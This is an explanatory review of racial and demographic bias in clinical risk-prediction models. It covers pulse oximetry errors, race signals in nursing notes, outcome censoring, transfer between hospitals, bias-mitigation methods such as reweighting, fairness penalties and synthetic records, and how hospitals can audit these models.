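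Pulse oximeter errors can hide dangerously low oxygen. Wong, Charpignon and colleagues (2021), in *Analysis of Discrepancies Between Pulse Oximetry and Arterial Oxygen Saturation Measurements*, examined 87,971 hospital encounters from five databases, including eICU and both versions of MIMIC. They looked for "hidden hypoxemia", in which the oximeter shows at least 88% but the true value is below 88%. This occurred in about 7% of Black patients, 6% of Hispanic patients and 5% of White and Asian patients. Among Black patients, 21% of those with hidden hypoxemia died in the hospital, compared with 15% of the others.

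Black patients were also less likely to have the blood test that would show a reading was wrong. Staff took an arterial sample in 2.8% of Black patients' encounters and 5.6% of White patients'. These figures combine hospitals with very different patients, so the gap may partly reflect where people received care.

Recorded race is only a rough guide to skin color. In *The impact of skin tone on performance of pulse oximeters*, Martin, Doidge and colleagues (2026) measured skin tone with an optical instrument in 903 ICU patients in England and tested five fingertip oximeters. The oximeters read 0.6 to 1.5 percentage points higher on darker skin than on lighter skin. When true oxygen saturation was 92% or lower, they still showed more than 94% in 8% to 62% of readings on darker skin and 1% to 27% on lighter skin, depending on the device. These oximeters were for home use, and the bedside monitors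 that feed ICU records may perform differently.

In *Evaluating the Impact of Pulse Oximetry Bias in Machine Learning*, Martins, Matos and colleagues (2024) tested whether oximeter errors affect predictions. They collected 163,396 pairs of oximeter readings and blood samples from MIMIC and eICU, with each pair taken within five minutes. They trained two decision-tree models that differed only in whether they used the oximeter reading or the blood value. Where the oximeter read at least three points too high, the oximeter model missed 41% of deaths and the blood model missed 37%.

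The oximeter-based model's overall accuracy was higher for these patients. Overly high readings make patients look healthier, so the model correctly predicts survival more often, which raises overall accuracy because more patients survive than die. An audit that checked only accuracy would have missed the harm.

The difference between the two models was not statistically significant for Black patients as a group, perhaps because averaging over all of them made the effect too small to detect. Suppose 30% of Black patients and 20% of White patients had readings at least three points too high, and each such reading raised the chance of a missed death by four percentage points. FNR would then rise by 1.2 points for Black patients and 0.8 points for White patients, a gap of 0.4 points. Oximeter error is therefore unlikely to explain the benchmark LSTM's 50% FNR for Black patients.

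The evidence that these errors change patients' care is also limited. *Racial and Ethnic Disparities in Occult Hypoxemia Prevalence and Clinical Outcomes*, a systematic review, found the evidence insufficient for firm conclusions. In *Path-specific effects for pulse-oximetry guided decisions in critical care*, Zhang, Jung and colleagues (2025) found little effect on how often patients were put on a ventilator and a somewhat larger effect on how long they stayed on it.

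A model trained on more records from Black patients could learn to adjust for the average error if it could identify which patients were Black, and to some extent it can. Velichkovska, Gjoreski and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in vital signs?*, matched 844 Black and 844 White eICU patients on age, sex, diagnosis and severity of illness. Using heart rate, breathing rate and oximeter readings, their model distinguished the two groups with an AUROC of 0.72. The AUROC fell to 0.60 when arterial oxygen values replaced the oximeter readings.

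But learning the average error would not reveal which patients have a wrong reading. Wong and colleagues found that true oxygen levels varied more among Black patients with the same oximeter reading, and the average error also changes with the reading itself. Better oximeters would help future patients but can't correct the readings already in MIMIC and eICU. The US Food and Drug Administration's draft *Pulse Oximeters for Medical Purposes* (2025) gives non-binding recommendations for testing the devices, partly because of concerns about skin pigmentation.

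### What nursing notes reveal about race

A model can identify a patient's race from clinical notes even after every mention of race is deleted. In *Write It Like You See It*, Adam, Yang and colleagues removed words such as "Black", "African-American" and "Caucasian" from nursing notes at the Boston hospital and at Columbia University's hospital in New York. Their best model distinguished Black from White patients with an AUROC of 0.83 in Boston and 0.78 in New York. When they also removed the 25 most predictive words for each race, the AUROC in Boston fell only to 0.73.

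The researchers then showed ten of the Boston notes to 42 physicians, who identified the patient's race correctly 54% of the time, barely better than chance. The physicians said about three quarters of their answers were complete guesses. A doctor reviewing a model's reasoning is therefore unlikely to notice that it is relying on race.

Some of the words that indicate a patient's race reflect illnesses that are more common in Black patients, such as sickle cell disease and asthma. Words for bruised, reddened or pale skin strongly indicated that a patient was White, which is harder to justify because nurses should record these signs in everyone. If nurses overlook bruising on darker skin, a model that treats "bruising" as a warning sign will underestimate Black patients' risk. Adam and colleagues caution that their analysis can't show whether nurses did overlook it.

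Nurses also described Black patients more negatively. In Boston, "very difficult" appeared in the notes of 4.9% of Black patients and 3.9% of White patients. In New York, "demanding" appeared in the notes of 1.2% of Black patients and 0.5% of White patients. Such words are not always judgments of the patient, since a "difficult stick" is someone whose veins are hard to find. Velichkovska and colleagues cite a study in which Black patients were 2.5 times as likely as White patients to have at least one negative descriptor in their records. It is unclear how much such words affect predictions of death, but they could do so indirectly if nurses write less about the symptoms of patients they consider demanding.

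To see how a model could turn such clues into unequal recommendations, Adam and colleagues ran a simulation with real notes and invented treatment decisions:

1. They selected 2,014 Black and 2,014 White adults from the Boston data.
2. They randomly assigned half the patients a condition that called for treatment, equally often in both groups.
3. They made the invented doctors treat White patients with the condition more often than Black patients with it.
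4. They trained a logistic regression to predict treatment from the condition and the notes, without mentions of race.

When the simulated doctors treated Black patients 10 percentage points less often, the model recommended treatment for them about 3 points less often. A 30-point treatment gap produced a gap of nearly 10 points in the recommendations. The two groups were the same size, so a shortage of Black patients can't explain the gaps in recommendations.

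The researchers suggest that the model reproduced only part of the bias because it couldn't identify race perfectly. With more notes to learn from, it might identify race better and reproduce more of the bias.

The simulation applies most directly to models that learn from clinicians' decisions. A model that predicts death would not copy unequal treatment in the same way, because death is not a clinician's decision. The simulation applies more directly to psychiatric readmission, because someone has to decide to admit the patient.

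### When the same outcome means different things

Recorded outcomes can also be wrong more often in one group. *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting* (Chang, Sjoding and Wiens, 2022) describes how this happens when researchers count untested patients as not having a disease. Suppose 20% of patients in each of two groups have a bloodstream infection, but doctors test 80% of the infected patients in one group and 60% in the other. If the test is always right, the records show infection rates of 16% and 12%. A model trained on these records will underestimate the infection rate in both groups, especially the second. It will still look well calibrated, because the data used to evaluate it contain the same error.

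Hospitals record a death whether or not they tested the patient, so ICU mortality avoids this problem. But death *in the hospital* depends on where dying patients spend their last days. Some go home or to a hospice and count as survivors in the data. Decisions to limit treatment also affect whether a patient dies during the stay or lives long enough to leave.

In a hypothetical example, two groups each have 1,000 ICU patients, of whom 100 are dying. In each group, the model flags 60 of the dying patients and 45 of the other 900. All the dying patients in the first group stay in the hospital, but 30 in the second group leave for a hospice, including 18 whom the model flagged.

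| | No hospice discharges | 30 hospice discharges |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded deaths | 100 | 70 |
| FNR | 40% | 40% |
| FPR | 5.0% | 6.8% |
| PPV | 57% | 40% |

The model identifies dying patients equally well in both groups, but it appears to raise more false alarms and overestimate risk in the second group. Sarkar and colleagues found that APACHE IVa and OASIS overestimated risk more for Black patients than for White patients. Hospice discharges could have contributed to this difference if Black patients left for a hospice more often than White patients, but would have hidden part of the overestimate if they left less often.

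Readmission depends on access to a bed. If 30% of patients in each of two groups relapse, but the hospital admits two thirds of those in one group and half of those in the other, the readmission rates will be 20% and 15%. In the matched Boston visits that Chang and colleagues (2024) studied, 37.7% of White patients and 35.0% of Black patients got a hospital bed. A difference of that size would lower a 20% readmission rate to 18.6%. Chang and colleagues excluded psychiatric visits, though, and psychiatric beds may be harder to get.

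The same problem affects the 2019 study's insurance result. Privately insured patients were readmitted to the psychiatric ward more often than publicly insured ones, but this may be because they could get a bed more easily, rather than because they relapsed more often.

Training on more records would only make the model predict the recorded outcome more precisely. Researchers need a better outcome measure, such as death within 30 days wherever it occurs. For psychiatry, they could count emergency visits and crisis calls as well as readmissions, although these also depend on whether patients seek help.

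### Moving a model to another hospital

These differences can vary between hospitals, so a model that treats groups equally in one hospital may not do so in another. Sarkar and colleagues found that patients of the same ethnicity with the same SOFA score had notably different mortality in eICU and MIMIC-III. A gap can even reverse between countries. *An Algorithmic Approach for Causal Health Equity* (2025) reports that in Australian data, minority patients admitted to intensive care were more likely than others to die in the hospital, while in MIMIC-IV they were less likely to.

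Singh, Mhasawade and Chunara (2022), in *Generalizability challenges of mortality risk prediction models*, tested such transfers using logistic regression with 14 inputs from the first day in intensive care. They trained a model at each of the ten eICU hospitals with the most stays and tested it at the others, then repeated the experiment with hospitals pooled into four US regions. To compare racial groups, they combined Black, Hispanic and Asian patients into one group and everyone else into another.

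| Median result | Between hospitals | Between regions |
|---|---|---|
| Stays from each hospital or region | 1,631 | 5,000 |
| AUROC in the new setting | 0.801 | 0.804 |
| Change in AUROC | −0.018 | −0.001 |
| Calibration slope | 0.85 | 0.97 |
| FNR gap between the racial groups, in either direction | 9.3 points | 4.0 points |

The models lost more accuracy in some transfers than in others. AUROC typically fell by 0.087 when the model came from the hospital with the most stays, which had unusually low mortality. The racial gaps had no consistent direction, as the model missed more deaths among minority patients than among other patients in some transfers and fewer in others.

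Singh and colleagues conclude that pooling hospitals did not remove the racial gaps, but chance could account for most of the remaining difference. They measured each gap's size regardless of direction, so random errors don't cancel out. If 7% of patients died and 16% belonged to the minority group, a test on 1,631 stays would include only about 18 minority deaths. If the true false-negative rate was 30% for everyone, chance alone would then produce a median gap of about 8 percentage points. With 5,000 stays, the median gap would be about 4.5 points, slightly more than the researchers found.

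Two of the regional gaps were reported as significantly above zero, but the test treated 100 overlapping samples of the same patients as independent. The 95% intervals for both gaps included zero.

To investigate why the hospitals differed, Singh and colleagues also used an algorithm that finds pairs of variables that stay related when others are held constant, and draws a diagram of possible causes. Recorded race was directly linked to nine of the 14 inputs, including most vital signs and laboratory values, and four of those nine were also directly linked to the hospital. The researchers infer that the relationship between race and a patient's measurements differs between hospitals.

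This could cause errors in a model's predictions even if race is not an input. For example, if long-standing kidney disease is more common among Black patients at the new hospital, the model could overestimate the risk of those with high creatinine. The diagram can't show that this happened, and race may stand in for differences in income, earlier care or treatment that eICU does not record.

More records can help if they come from the hospital that will use the model. Pooling hospitals within a region also improved calibration, though the larger training sets may explain some of that. But local records may not be enough to correct a racial gap. One of the ten hospitals had only 74 Black, Hispanic and Asian patients in total, so a model for that hospital would need training data on these groups from elsewhere.

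## Can rebalancing the data or changing the training close the gaps?

Rebalancing the training data or changing the training objective can narrow a gap on one chosen measure, but seldom makes predictions more accurate for the worse-off group. Several reported gains could come simply from flagging more patients, which a hospital can also do by lowering the model's threshold.

| Remedy | What researchers change | Main risk |
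|---|---|---|
| Reweighting or resampling | How much each patient counts in training | The model depends heavily on a few patients |
| Separate models | Each group gets its own model | Each model has too few records to learn from |
| Fairness penalty | Training adds a cost for unequal predictions | Predictions get worse for everyone |
| Worst-group training | Training concentrates on the group with the largest error | That error may be impossible to reduce |
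| Synthetic records | A program generates artificial patients for small groups | The artificial patients repeat or distort the real ones |
| Social variables | The model also uses data such as neighborhood income | Area averages are a poor guide to one patient |

*Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (2026) notes that fairness methods often add complexity, reduce overall accuracy or need a lot of tuning.

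### Giving small groups more weight

With reweighting, a patient with a weight of 10 counts as ten patients. If the five ethnic groups in the 2018 ICU data had equal total weight, each Hispanic patient would count about 22 times as much as each White patient. Training would then not make the change from the earlier example, which helped White patients slightly and harmed Hispanic patients much more.

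Resampling has a similar effect. Researchers can copy the records of small groups or discard records of large ones. But cutting every group to the size of the smallest (583 Asian patients) would leave only 2,915 of about 25,900 patients.

Reweighting adds no information about the small groups. A common estimate of the information in a weighted data set is the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of the squared weights. By this estimate, if the five groups had equal weight, the 2018 data would contain about as much information as 6,800 equally weighted patients. In terms of the earlier decomposition, reweighting can reduce the bias from fitting a model mostly to the largest group, but it tends to increase variance and leaves noise unchanged.

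### Penalizing unequal predictions

With a fairness penalty, training minimizes

prediction error + λ × R,

where R measures how much predictions differ between groups and λ sets how much that difference matters. For equal opportunity, R can compare the average predicted risk of patients who died in each group with the average for everyone who died. If these averages are 40% in a large group and 30% in a group with a quarter as many deaths, the overall average is 38% and R is 0.02² + 0.08² = 0.0068.

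The best way to reduce R would be to recognize more of the dying patients in the small group. If their records don't distinguish them from survivors, training can reduce R only by raising the scores of the whole small group or lowering scores in the large one, and either change makes the predictions less accurate.

Pfohl, Foryciarz and Shah (2020), in *An Empirical Characterization of Fair Machine Learning For Clinical Risk Prediction*, tested six such penalties with neural networks on 25 combinations of database, outcome and patient attribute. The data came from Stanford hospital records, US insurance claims and MIMIC-III, and the outcomes included death, long stays and readmission within 30 days.

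With few exceptions, penalizing violations of equalized odds or equal opportunity lowered accuracy in every group, and heavier penalties (larger values of λ) lowered it further. These penalties also generally worsened calibration. In one readmission model, an equal opportunity penalty almost eliminated the difference in predictions between age groups, but AUROC fell sharply for all of them. Penalties for violating demographic parity had more varied effects and sometimes barely changed accuracy. Some penalties failed to reduce the inequality they targeted. In another readmission model, the heaviest penalty for unequal opportunity between women and men slightly increased that inequality.

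The clearest exception was for Black patients in the Stanford readmission model. Without a penalty, their AUROC was 0.66, compared with 0.71 for White patients. With a demographic parity penalty, the AUROC for Black patients rose to 0.69, but the test set contained only about 45 readmissions among them, so this gain could be due to chance.

Pfohl and colleagues caution that results from training with penalties may overstate how much accuracy is lost in making a model fairer, and that training with a fixed limit on the gap might lose less. Researchers can also penalize only some causes of a gap. *A pipeline for enabling path-specific causal fairness in observational health data* (2026) sorts variables into confounders, which can affect the outcome independently of group membership, and mediators, which lie on a path from group to outcome. Researchers then choose which paths to target, but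 the result depends on sorting the variables correctly.

### Training for the worst-off group

Worst-group training, or distributionally robust optimization, adjusts the groups' weights during training, giving more weight to groups with larger errors. A common rule multiplies each group's weight by e^(step size × error), then rescales the weights to add up to 1. With a step size of 1, two groups that start with equal weights and have errors of 0.3 and 0.5 would get weights of 45% and 55%.

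Giving more weight to the group with the largest error can fail when base rates differ. A group with higher mortality usually has a larger error even if its predictions are as good as the records allow, so training may keep adding weight to a group it can't improve. In *A comparison of approaches to improve worst-case predictive model performance*, Pfohl, Zhang and colleagues (2022) therefore also tested versions that subtract the error expected from the base rate or compare the groups' AUROCs.

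Researchers compared ordinary training on all patients with training aimed at improving results for the worst-off group, separate models for each group, balanced sampling, and choosing model settings by the result for the worst-off group. They used data from 212,140 Stanford patients, 21,139 ICU patients in MIMIC-III and 30,680 in eICU, and measured AUROC, calibration error and average prediction error.

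With few exceptions, no method beat ordinary training for any group. Ordinary training was the best method overall and for every group in both ICU databases, and no method improved the Stanford readmission model. For deaths at Stanford, balanced sampling roughly halved the already small calibration error for Black patients. Choosing a model by its lowest group AUROC raised AUROC for women by 0.007, although women already had a higher AUROC than men (0.85 against 0.78). Worst-group training on age groups lowered AUROC and worsened calibration, especially for younger patients.

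One likely reason is that a large neural network can learn different patterns for different groups without special weights. Pfohl and colleagues note that the remedies might help more with simpler models, smaller data sets or extreme imbalance. The psychiatric readmission data fit those conditions better than the ICU data do, but these experiments did not include psychiatric data.

The study could also have missed moderate gains because some groups were small. In the ICU data, the researchers merged Asian and Hispanic patients into "Other", so the results don't show whether a method helped either group. They conclude that improving predictions for a group may require data from more patients in that group, or new variables that make their outcomes easier to predict.

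### Why duplicating deaths seemed to work

Afrose and colleagues reported much larger gains with the benchmark LSTM, which had missed half the deaths among Black patients in MIMIC-III. They call their method "double prioritized" because it favors patients who belong to a small group and also had the rarer outcome. To build a model for Black patients, they:

1. copied the records of Black patients who died and added them to the full training set, making 19 versions with one to 19 copies;
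2. trained an LSTM on each version and on the original data;
3. recalibrated each model on a separate set of patients and chose one threshold for everyone, using the F1 score and balanced accuracy;
4. took the three models with the highest balanced accuracy and kept the one with the highest AUPRC for Black patients.

A hospital would use this model only for Black patients and build separate models for other groups. Each model is still trained on everyone's records. A model trained only on one small group's records did worse than the original model on almost every measure.

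In four groups with poor original results, sensitivity rose by 6% to 38% in relative terms. For patients aged 90 or over, it rose from 51% to 66%. If Black patients had the 38% gain, their sensitivity would have risen from 50% to 69%, and the model would have correctly predicted about six more of their roughly 30 deaths in the test set.

The choice of measures could explain much of the difference from Pfohl and colleagues' 2022 results, because sensitivity depends on a threshold and AUROC does not. Copying the records of patients who died makes death look more common than it is, so the model predicts higher risks. If each death counts five times, a patient with a true risk of 10% (odds of 1 to 9) appears to have odds of 5 to 9, or a risk of 36%. If all scores rise in this way, the order of the patients and the AUROC stay the same, but at a fixed threshold the model identifies more of the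 deaths and raises more false alarms.

Afrose and colleagues duplicated the records of patients in one group who died, and recalibrated on all patients. Recalibration would undo a rise in scores that affected everyone equally, but that group's scores could stay too high if the network recognized its members from their measurements. Race was not an input, but Velichkovska and colleagues showed that vital signs contain some information about it. Scores that stayed too high would have a similar effect to lowering the threshold for that group.

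Balanced accuracy can also improve when a threshold falls. In this invented example, one model makes predictions for 1,000 patients, of whom 100 die.

| | Higher threshold | Lower threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths found | 50 | 65 |
| False alarms | 90 | 162 |
| Balanced accuracy | 70% | 73.5% |
| Flagged patients who die (PPV) | 36% | 29% |

Sensitivity rises by 30% in relative terms, although the model ranks patients exactly as before. The hospital correctly flags 15 more of the patients who die and raises 72 more false alarms. That trade-off may be worthwhile, but it doesn't require a new model.

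Some of the ICU results suggest that extra emphasis on deaths may have mattered more than learning patterns specific to a group. For patients under 30, balanced accuracy fell because the new model wrongly flagged more survivors. For Hispanic and Asian patients, the model trained with copies of Black patients' deaths correctly predicted more deaths than the models built for their own groups. The evidence for group-specific learning is stronger in the researchers' breast cancer data, where the model built for a group had the highest sensitivity for that group in five of six cases.

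Afrose and colleagues also tried changing only the threshold for each group. This made little difference in large groups and worsened results in small ones, which had too few patients to set a reliable threshold. They conclude that adjusting thresholds is not enough. But they chose these thresholds to maximize F1 and balanced accuracy, not to match the new models' false positive rates. A better test would compare the original and new models within each group at the same false positive rate.

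### Reweighting and balancing in MIMIC-IV

Al Noman and colleagues showed how much a remedy's apparent success can depend on the measure used. They trained an LSTM on 17,883 ICU stays, of which 12.0% ended in death, and tested it on 4,400 stays with 494 deaths. They compared this baseline with four changes: removing sensitive attributes such as ethnicity, reweighting patients, rescaling the scores without changing their order, and retraining the final layers on equal numbers from 30 combinations of ethnicity, gender and insurance. They used a 50% threshold for predicting death throughout.

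Reweighting cut the false positive rate (FPR) to near zero in every group, but median sensitivity across ethnic groups fell to between about 15% and 45%, compared with roughly 70% to 96% for the baseline and the other methods. Reweighting would have looked better than the alternatives in an audit that measured only false positives. It would also have looked better in one that measured only overall accuracy, because 89% of the test patients survived.

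The reweighted model also had a high AUROC, so it probably still ranked patients well but gave them lower scores. With a threshold below 50%, it might have identified many of the deaths it missed. The comparison therefore shows only that reweighting was a poor choice at the 50% threshold.

Demographic balancing had a milder effect. The median false positive rate fell from about 23% to 18% for Medicaid patients, from 31% to 23% for Medicare patients and from 23% to 18% for those with other insurance. Sensitivity in these groups stayed around 80% or higher.

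The balanced training set was probably small, because each of the 30 combinations could contribute only as many stays as the smallest had. The smallest combination in the test data has nine patients. If the training data had the same proportions, its smallest combination would have about 37 stays, and the balanced set would have about 1,100, or 6% of the original. The researchers used that set to train new layers with almost 200,000 weights, so a different random sample could have produced noticeably different errors.

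Including equal numbers of patients from each group did not equalize the error rates. The earlier contrast in sensitivity among Black women (94.4% with Medicare and 40.0% with other insurance) is uncertain, because the second figure is based on only five deaths and has a 95% confidence interval of 12% to 77%. The false positive rates in some larger subgroups are more reliable. Among women of "Other" ethnicity, the rate was 37% for those with Medicare and 21% for those with other insurance, with about 100 survivors in each group.

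Al Noman and colleagues deliberately balanced the number of patients but not the number of deaths, so mortality could still differ between combinations. They recommend comparing this approach with balancing both. That would be harder with real records, because it would divide the data into as many as 60 groups, some with very few deaths.

### Correcting for race and sex together

A model can have similar error rates for women and men, and for Black and White patients, but still do badly for Black women. Lett, Shahbandegan and colleagues (2025), in *Intersectional and Marginal Debiasing in Prediction Models for Emergency Admissions*, compared correcting bias for each attribute separately with correcting it for combinations of attributes. They used 160,016 emergency visits in MIMIC-IV and 22,222 at Boston Children's Hospital to predict whether a patient would need a hospital bed.

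The first method, multicalibration, adjusts a finished model. A program takes, for example, all Black women with predicted risks between 20% and 30%. If their average predicted risk differs from their observed admission rate by more than one percentage point, the program shifts their predictions. It repeats this for other groups and risk ranges, ignoring very small groups, until none needs correction. The second method changes the training, aiming to raise overall balanced accuracy while lowering the highest false negative rate (FNR) in any group.

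| Average across combined groups | No correction | Each attribute separately | Combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration error, MIMIC-IV | 8.3 points | 7.4 points | 6.5 points |
| Calibration error, Boston Children's | 11.1 points | 8.6 points | 8.0 points |
| FNR, MIMIC-IV | 14.2% | 13.2% | 12.5% |

At Boston Children's, correcting for combinations lowered the false-negative rate from 10.8% to 10.2%. AUROC stayed within 0.01 of the original at both hospitals, but precision at Boston Children's fell when the threshold was very high.

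These results are more encouraging than Pfohl and colleagues', but FNR improved by less than two percentage points. When a model ranks patients about as well as before, finding more admissions usually means more false alarms, and the article's main results don't report false alarms by group. The very small p-values also overstate the certainty, because the significance tests compared 100 random splits of the same patients.

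The calibration gains are larger, but better calibrated predictions of admission don't necessarily improve care. In the MIMIC-IV data, 39% of White patients' visits and 14% of Black patients' visits ended in admission. Age and illness may explain much of this difference. But if doctors also admitted too few Black patients, a better calibrated model would reproduce those decisions more closely.

Correcting for one attribute can also affect another. For example, if women make up a larger share of Black patients than of White patients, giving Black patients more weight also gives women more weight. According to Al Noman and colleagues, Yoon and Kwak's study of deaths in MIMIC-IV, *Single-axis fairness interventions produce asymmetric cross-axis effects in clinical prediction* (2026), found that remedies aimed at race alone or gender alone had side effects on the other attribute, and that conclusions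 about the remedies depended on the measure. Paraschou, Clemmensen and Das (2026), in *Intra-Fairness Dynamics*, describe a similar "bias spillover" when developers train language models to be fairer on a single attribute.

### Synthetic records

Researchers can also generate artificial patients. *Improving medical machine learning models with generative balancing for equity and excellence* (Theodorou, Danek and colleagues, 2025) introduced a method called FairPlay, which trains a language model on sequences of diagnoses and laboratory results instead of ordinary text, with each patient's group and outcome attached. The model then generates records for rare groups and outcomes, such as Black patients who died, which the researchers add to the real training data.

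The team tested FairPlay on 164,864 eICU records and 190,252 MIMIC-IV records, using five types of prediction model. The average F1 score for predicting mortality rose by up to 21% in relative terms. The score improved in every group, and the gaps between groups shrank.

The F1 score depends on the risk threshold for predicting death. In the eICU data, only 8.8% of records ended in death, and an ordinary model would give few patients a risk above 50%. If the prediction models used that common threshold, adding synthetic deaths could raise F1 just by raising the predicted risks, as copied deaths can. Comparing AUROC and calibration by group would help separate this effect from better prediction. The inputs also included laboratory results from throughout the hospital stay, so the gains may not carry over to a model that predicts death on the first or second day.

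Synthetic records add no new patients. If a database has few deaths in a group, the generator has to base its records on those few deaths and on patterns from other groups. Using those patterns helps if they also apply to the group with few deaths, but can cause prediction errors if they don't. The generator would also reproduce any faulty oxygen readings and missing tests in the original data.

Some synthetic data sets have made representation worse. *The Problem of Fairness in Synthetic Healthcare Data* examines a synthetic version of MIMIC-III in which Black patients were highly underrepresented and White and Asian patients were highly overrepresented. FairPlay avoids this problem by setting how many records to generate for each group, but those records can still describe unrealistic patients.

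### Adding data about neighborhoods

Adding social variables is the only remedy in the table that gives the model new information about patients' circumstances. *Evaluating the Impact of Social Determinants on Health Prediction* (Yang, Kwak and colleagues, 2023) tested their value by linking 42,665 ICU patients in MIMIC-IV to data on income, education, transport and other conditions where they lived, then predicting death in hospital, death within a year and readmission within 30 days.

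The extra data did not improve AUROC for any of these outcomes. To protect patients' privacy, the researchers used county averages, and one of their three sources provided only 56 different sets of values for the whole database. They repeated the readmission test with patients from across the United States, and AUROC was 0.60 with or without the social variables. This fits Ren and colleagues' finding that zip-code data seldom helped predict psychiatric readmission.

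Adding county health data did change other measures. In a mortality model that used notes and structured records, calibration error fell from 0.11 to 0.03 and the false-positive rate from 9% to 4%, but sensitivity also fell. In the readmission model, calibration error fell from 0.39 to 0.35. Only 6% of patients were readmitted, so an error of this size suggests that the predicted risks were far too high. Ordinary recalibration could probably have corrected most of this error without any social data.

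Yang and colleagues also looked at patients with diabetes as a whole and in four groups: Black patients, women, people over 75 and people who did not speak English. Across 405 comparisons of calibration error, FPR and sensitivity, the social variables significantly improved 19 results and worsened 14. Chance alone would produce about 20 significant results. For Black patients, seven improved and seven worsened.

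Social data about each patient might help more. Such data improved predictions in some studies, but hospitals rarely collect it in a standard form. For predicting psychiatric readmission, knowing whether a patient has somewhere to live after discharge would be more useful than knowing the county's average income.

### Is it acceptable to make one group's predictions worse?

A model that misses 40% of deaths in one group and 50% in another violates equal opportunity. A hospital could satisfy it by raising the first group's threshold until the model misses 50% of deaths there too. For every 100 deaths in the first group, the model would fail to flag ten more, and nobody in the second group would benefit. Petersen and colleagues consider this leveling down especially undesirable in health care. Case-based prompting similarly closed a racial gap by making a language model miss more deaths among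 Black patients.

The usual response is to aim for the best achievable result for the worst-off group instead of equality. Lett and colleagues chose to lower the highest FNR because making predictions worse for other groups does not help meet that goal. But if the worst-off group's records lack the necessary information, its error may stay the same, as it mostly did in Pfohl and colleagues' experiments. The hospital then has to decide whether the model is good enough to use for that group despite the remaining gap.

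The case for equal error rates is stronger when groups compete for the same staff. If senior doctors can review only 20 patients a day, flagging fewer patients in the first group leaves more reviews for the second. Suppose this lets the hospital lower the second group's threshold, so that it flags five more of the patients who die in that group for every ten more it misses in the first. The second group benefits, but more patients overall die without being flagged. Whether that exchange is fair depends on how care should be shared, which the gap in FNR doesn't measure.

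## What should a hospital check before and after using such a model?

A hospital should first decide what staff will do when the model flags a patient, because that determines which errors cause harm. It can then test the model on its own patients, compare errors by group, and keep repeating the test while the model is in use.

### What a flag leads to

| A flag prompts | Harm to a patient the model misses | Harm to a patient it flags wrongly |
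|---|---|---|
| Review by a senior doctor | Gets worse without the review | Little, but another patient may wait longer |
| Talk about limiting treatment | May get treatment they would have refused | May give up treatment that would have worked |
| Visit or call after psychiatric discharge | Goes home without support | Little |
| Longer psychiatric stay | Leaves too early | Spends extra days on a ward, perhaps against their will |

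Hospitals already use mortality scores to prompt goals-of-care conversations, in which a doctor asks a seriously ill patient what treatment they would want if they got worse. *Considerations in the reliability and fairness audits of predictive models* explains that a patient the model misses may not get the care they would have chosen. In a survey of Californians, 70% said they would prefer to die at home, but only 30% of deaths in 2009 happened there. A false alarm can also do harm, since a patient who would have recovered may hear that death is likely.

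The same gap can therefore harm either group. *Evaluating equity in performance of an electronic health record-based 6-month mortality risk* (Teeple, Chivers and colleagues, 2023) used 58,464 hospital encounters in one health system to test a model that prompts a consultation for palliative care, which focuses on relieving symptoms and planning care. The model's false negative rate was 4.9 percentage points higher for Black patients than for White patients, and its false positive rate was 6.0 points lower.

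If 10% of each group died within six months, the model would miss about five more deaths per 1,000 Black patients than per 1,000 White patients, and raise about 54 fewer false alarms. If the consultation brings pain relief and time to plan, Black patients are worse off because the model flags them less often. But if doctors use it to press for limits on treatment, White patients are harmed more, because more of those who would have lived are flagged.

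Overall accuracy was 5.1 points higher for Black patients, so someone auditing accuracy alone would have concluded that the model favored them. AUROC and calibration did not differ consistently. Teeple and colleagues suspect that age explains part of the pattern, because the model gives younger patients lower scores and the Black patients were younger on average.

*Diagnostic suspicion bias and machine learning* warns that a low score for an untested patient could falsely reassure a doctor, who might then delay testing and leave the patient worse off than without the model.

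### What to ask before testing the model

Some problems don't show up in error rates. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application* (Wang, Landers and colleagues, 2022) suggests that a hospital define how it will use a model, collect the existing evidence on it, and then answer 11 questions about six sources of bias.

| Source of bias | What the hospital should ask | Example |
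|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Does the recorded outcome reflect patients' needs? | Readmission measures use of hospitals, not illness |
| Model design | Does the model leave out important inputs? | The LACE readmission score has only four |
| Training patients | Do they resemble the hospital's own patients? | A skin cancer model learned mostly from light skin |
| Measurement | Do the inputs mean the same thing in every group? | Some groups have less complete histories |
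| Testing | Has anyone compared the model's errors between groups? | Nobody had for four common readmission models |
| Human response | Will staff treat the same score differently? | Judges responded differently to risk scores for rich and poor defendants |

In one experiment, judges read descriptions of criminal cases with or without a risk score. Adding the score lowered the probability of a prison sentence from 59.5% to 44.4% for affluent defendants and raised it from 45.8% to 61.2% for poorer ones. Doctors may react differently, but the experiment shows that unequal decisions can arise from how people use a prediction.

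Wang and colleagues (2022) applied the checklist to four readmission models: LACE, HOSPITAL, HATRIX and the Johns Hopkins ACG system. LACE and HOSPITAL raised the most concerns and HATRIX the fewest. ACG had the most unanswered questions, including one about prescriptions. Its developers used insurance claims, which list a drug only if the patient collects it. Many hospitals instead run the model on their own records, which list every drug a doctor prescribes. Black patients fill fewer of their prescriptions on average, so using hospital records instead of claims could affect their scores more.

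The checklist can't show how large a gap is, but it covers errors that an audit would miss. For example, the researchers worry that readmission models underestimate the needs of people who have trouble getting care, because their relapses may never appear in the data as readmissions.

### A local audit

Gupta, Sasaki and colleagues (2025), in *Developing and Applying the BE-FAIR Equity Framework to a Population Health Predictive* *Model*, estimate that a part-time statistical analyst can do this kind of evaluation, even for a model from an outside vendor. A hospital could proceed as follows:

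1. Select all patients from the past two or three years who would have been eligible for a score. Use only the data that staff would have had at the time, and count the patients in each group for whom the model could not produce a score.
2. Define the groups in advance, including at least sex, race and ethnicity, age and insurance. Keep patients of unknown race as a separate group, because they may be unusually ill.
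3. Apply the threshold that staff will use, not the software's default.
4. Calculate each group's FNR and FPR with 95% confidence intervals. Compare predicted with observed risk, especially near the threshold.
5. Combine attributes, such as race and sex, where numbers allow. With 50 deaths in a subgroup, an FNR of 40% is accurate to within about 14 points. With 10 deaths, the margin is about 30 points.
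6. Run the model for a few months without showing the scores to staff, and check that the results hold for new patients.
7. Apply a decision rule that the hospital wrote before anyone saw the results.

The rule could set the largest FNR gap the hospital will accept, say 10 percentage points. Suppose the model misses 80 of 200 deaths among men (40%) and 66 of 120 among women (55%). The gap is 15 points, with a 95% confidence interval from about 4 to 26 points. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but the true gap could be above or below the 10-point limit.

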